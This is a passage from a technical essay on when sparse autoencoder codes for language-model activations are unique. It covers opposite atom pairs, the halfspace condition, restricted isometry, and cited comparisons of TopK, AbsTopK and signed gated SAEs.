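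The projection can also map different atoms to the same vector. If the dictionary contained (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8, 0), both would become (0.8, 0). A code could then use either atom in place of the other, with the pair making up the difference. An exact pair therefore makes latents interchangeable if their atoms differ only along its axis.

A few pairs also take up dimensions, but this is a smaller problem. If the other atoms outnumber the remaining dimensions, their codes with up to k active latents can all be unique only if at least 2k + 1 dimensions remain. One hundred exact pairs on independent axes would reduce the number of dimensions from 2,304 to 2,204, and the largest possible k from 1,151 to 1,101.

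### Near pairs

This projection is useless for most real-valued dictionaries. Their atoms are in general position, so if a dictionary fails the condition and has more atoms than dimensions, L is the whole space and the projection sends every atom to zero.

An approximate version removes only the axes of the near pairs. Projecting out the difference between a pair's two atoms leaves each with at most the length of their midpoint, which is √((1 + ρ)/2) for a cosine of ρ. After removing the axes of all the pairs, what is left of the paired latents' contribution has length at most

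√((1 + ρ)/2) × (total activation of the paired latents)

where ρ is the cosine of the least opposite pair. If the total activation is 5, this error is at most 0.35 for a cosine of −0.99 and 1.12 for a cosine of −0.9. In the second case, the leftovers could imitate an unpaired latent with an activation of about 1.

The bound is useful only for codes whose paired latents have limited total activation. A dictionary that fails the condition also has codes with arbitrarily large totals, and for these the error has no limit.

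The other atoms must also meet the condition after the projection, preferably with a large margin. The linear program for the halfspace condition can test this if one leaves out the paired atoms and requires h to be perpendicular to each pair's difference. If the other atoms pass, the results for noisy codes could apply to the unpaired latents, with the leftover treated as noise. Those results would still need the null space property to limit the error in the code.

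Merging the nearly opposite pairs is another option. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, calculate how much is lost by merging two directions that are equally important and never occur together. If their cosine is c, with c at most zero, the best shared atom loses an average fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. The loss is 0.5% at a cosine of −0.99, 5% at −0.9 and 50% for perpendicular directions, so merging loses little only when the directions are nearly opposite.

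### Fixing the sum of the code

Requiring every code to have the same known sum also restores the halfspace condition. This requirement appends a row of ones to W, which gives all the atoms a positive component in a common direction.

This is enough to make every code unique for the altered planar dictionary. Its only null vectors are multiples of (1, 1.2, 1), and adding any nonzero multiple to a code changes the sum.

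Two exact pairs are enough to bring back some ambiguity. If the atoms are u, −u, v and −v, then (1, 1, −1, −1) is a null vector whose entries sum to zero. The codes (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) therefore have the same reconstruction and the same sum. Every code with one active latent is still unique if the atoms are distinct unit vectors, because no unit vector is a weighted average of other unit vectors.

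A code with two or more active latents can also be unique if it never activates both members of a pair and has the smallest possible sum. If the sum is fixed at a larger value, two exact pairs give at least two ways to distribute the excess. Preferring a small sum instead of fixing it would remove this ambiguity.

The sum of an activation's code can't be determined from the activation, so the SAE's builder would have to impose one. With a fixed sum of 1, every reconstruction is a weighted average of the points b + wᵢ. Shifting all the atoms by one vector and the bias by its opposite then leaves every reconstruction unchanged. A large enough shift puts all the atoms on one side of a hyperplane, which also explains why fixing the sum restores the condition.

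### Atoms in the convex hull of the data

Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs in 2025. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026), this design directly restricts the atoms to the convex hull of the data and makes the learned dictionaries more consistent between training runs.

Whether such a dictionary meets the halfspace condition depends on where the origin is. If some vector h has a positive inner product with every activation, it also has a positive inner product with every weighted average of activations, so the condition holds. If h has length one and its inner product with every activation is at least m, the condition still holds when atoms lie outside the hull, as long as each atom is less than m away from the hull.

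The margin could be large. If every activation is within an angle θ of h, where θ is less than 90 degrees, then every atom is also within θ of h, and the margin is at least cos θ. Suppose the mean activation is as far from the origin as a typical activation is from the mean, and the variation is spread evenly over 2,304 dimensions. Then a typical activation makes an angle of about 45 degrees with the mean, and the margin is about 0.7. Activations in real language models vary much more along some axes than others, so whether the inner products are positive needs to be checked on the data.

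Subtracting the mean from the activations before training removes this guarantee. The origin is then the average of the data, so it lies inside the convex hull, and no h has a positive inner product with every activation. The atoms may still lie on one side of a hyperplane, but the hull can also contain atoms that point in opposite directions.

Even a large margin doesn't guarantee many unique codes. Suppose each atom is m + vᵢ, where m is a shared offset and every vᵢ is perpendicular to it. The component of the reconstruction along m then determines the sum of the code, which leaves the fixed-sum problem for the vᵢ. If the vᵢ still include two exactly opposite pairs, some codes with two active latents are ambiguous, however large the offset makes the margin.

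### Uniqueness among the codes that occur

Nelson and colleagues propose a condition that covers only combinations of latents that the SAE actually uses. They draw two codes at random and take the set S of all latents active in either. For every vector z that is zero outside S, positive or negative, they require

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

This is an approximate restricted isometry property. The classical version requires the same of every set of latents up to a given size, which is impractical to check in a large dictionary.

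If δ is less than 1, two different codes that both occur can't have the same reconstruction. Their difference z is zero outside S, so Wz = 0 would force z to be zero. The distance between two such codes is at most the distance between their reconstructions divided by √(1 − δ). This argument needs neither nonnegativity nor the halfspace condition, but a code that the encoder never produces could still have the same reconstruction as one that it does.

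Opposite atoms violate the requirement even if they are never active together, because one might be active on the first randomly chosen input and the other on the second, so that S contains both. Setting z to 1 on each of them gives ‖z‖² = 2 and ‖Wz‖² = 2 + 2ρ, so δ must be at least 0.99 for a pair with a cosine of −0.99. Merging the pair into one signed latent avoids this problem, as it does for the spark.

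Suppose two SAEs from separate training runs meet the requirement, reconstruct almost every input with small error, and have active latents and activation values that vary enough. Nelson and colleagues also prove that the two dictionaries and their codes then nearly agree, up to the order and signs of the atoms, and that the differences vanish as the error goes to zero. While formalising the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, they found that their original assumption about variation was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

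It is unclear how well the theorem describes real SAEs. Nelson and colleagues measure the average squared deviation of the eigenvalues of W_SᵀW_S from 1, where W_S contains the atoms in a set S of 80 latents. On a language model with 768-dimensional activations, the average was 0.183 for an ordinary TopK SAE and 0.114 for a signed SAE trained to reduce it. Random unit atoms would give about 79/768, or 0.103. But the theorem depends on the largest deviation, which can be large even when the average is small. If 80 atoms were perpendicular except for one exactly opposite pair, the average would be only 0.025, while δ would be 1.

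### AbsTopK

In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) merge opposite features during training. They show that TopK is one step of a standard sparse coding algorithm that allows at most k nonzero entries and no negative ones. Allowing negative entries gives AbsTopK, which selects entries by absolute value, so one latent can represent both directions along an axis. In one example, the same latent is positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

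An AbsTopK SAE has the same reconstructions as a nonnegative SAE that uses the dictionary [W, −W] and never activates both a direction and its opposite. That dictionary always fails the halfspace condition. Signed designs therefore don't make the condition hold, and any uniqueness they have comes from sparsity.

Zhu and colleagues trained TopK, AbsTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on two layers of each of four language models, with 16 times as many atoms as dimensions. They report that AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error at most of the sparsity levels. It also scored higher than TopK in all eight layers on spurious correlation removal, a test that switches off latents to stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant clue, such as gender when predicting a profession. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, AbsTopK scored 0.27 and TopK scored 0.20. But TopK scored higher in two of the eight layers on sparse probing,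 which tests whether a few latents can identify a known concept.

Nelson and colleagues found the opposite for reconstruction. They trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms and 40 active latents on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and on the image model DINOv2. They then compared runs that differed only in their random seeds:

| Measure | Pythia-160M, TopK | Pythia-160M, AbsTopK | DINOv2, TopK | DINOv2, AbsTopK |
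|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.217 | 0.235 |
| Similarity of matched atoms between runs | 0.813 | 0.873 | 0.836 | 0.862 |
| Overlap of active latents between runs | 0.398 | 0.631 | 0.519 | 0.524 |

Similarity is the average absolute cosine after matching atoms between two runs. Overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. AbsTopK reconstructed worse on both models but gave more consistent dictionaries. Its codes were much more consistent on Pythia-160M but barely more consistent on DINOv2.

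The higher error must come from the encoder or its training, not from allowing signed codes. Any nonnegative code with 40 active latents is also an allowed signed code, so with the same dictionary and an ideal encoder, AbsTopK would do at least as well. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training might explain why their result disagrees with Zhu and colleagues', but neither paper isolates the cause.

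On synthetic data, Nelson and colleagues found lower error with AbsTopK (0.318) than with TopK (0.447). They generated the data from 4,096 atoms with positive and negative coefficients, so a nonnegative SAE would need 8,192 atoms to represent every direction, and theirs had 4,096. The experiment shows that signed codes help when every axis is used in both directions, but it doesn't show how many such axes a language model has.

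The spurious correlation scores conflict too. On Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues measured 0.381 for TopK and 0.330 for AbsTopK. They suggest that the test may favour TopK because it works by setting latents to zero, which clearly means absence in a nonnegative code but may mean the middle of an axis in a signed one.

They also tested an encoder that refines its signed code over five steps, with the penalty meant to reduce the eigenvalue deviation. On Pythia-160M, the reconstruction error fell to 0.148, the lowest in their experiments, but the overlap between runs also fell, to 0.375, so better reconstruction doesn't ensure more reproducible codes.

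### Signed latents at half the width

Wieciech and colleagues tested whether a signed SAE needs only half as many latents. Their design extends the Gated SAE, which calculates separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Each signed latent has a dead zone around zero and can be active on either side of it. It needs three more parameters than an ordinary gated latent, so by their calculation the design saves parameters once about 0.3% of features come in opposite pairs.

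One experiment compared a signed SAE with 16,384 latents to a Gated SAE with 32,768, at three sites in each of two language models with 2,048-dimensional activations. With 64 active latents on average, the signed SAE explained a fraction of variance that differed from the Gated SAE's by −0.008 to +0.022. The signed SAE's share of dead latents was 35 to 82 percentage points lower.

But on the MLP output of Pythia-1B, about 73% of the wider SAE's latents were dead at a similar sparsity, leaving roughly 8,800, while nearly all of the signed SAE's latents were alive. The signed SAE's good performance at half the width therefore doesn't show that half the latents in a nonnegative SAE are redundant opposites.

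The comparison at equal width is more informative. When both SAEs had 16,384 latents, the signed SAE explained more variance on the two MLP outputs, by 0.017 and 0.013. It showed no clear gain on the residual streams, where the differences were +0.0001 and −0.002, and it did slightly worse on the attention outputs.

Training was also less stable for a signed SAE with 32,768 latents, which repeatedly lost its ability to reconstruct the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B. Wieciech and colleagues traced the start of the collapse to the step when the thresholds began to train. Runs that reset the thresholds of dead latents did not collapse at either width.

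Between 4% and 77% of the signed latents, depending on the site and width, were active often enough on both sides for Wieciech and colleagues to measure each side separately. Some of these latents may combine unrelated features, so the percentages don't show how many opposite features the language model has. In a blinded audit, a judge could rarely name the two sides' meanings as opposites, and the same was true of nearly opposite pairs in ordinary Gated SAEs.

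Wieciech and colleagues intervened on the language models and found that a single signed latent could push their behaviour in both directions, while a pair of opposite nonnegative latents did not act as a single two-way control. This supports using signed latents to control a model, even when the two directions have no clear names.

Where an axis really has two sides, a signed code can represent both with one atom, while a nonnegative code needs two. Zero has a simpler meaning in a nonnegative code. In experiments by Nelson and colleagues, AbsTopK's dictionaries were more reproducible than TopK's, but TopK reconstructed real activations better. When atoms outnumber dimensions, only nonnegative codes can be unique without a preference for sparsity, and they lose that advantage if the dictionary fails the halfspace condition.
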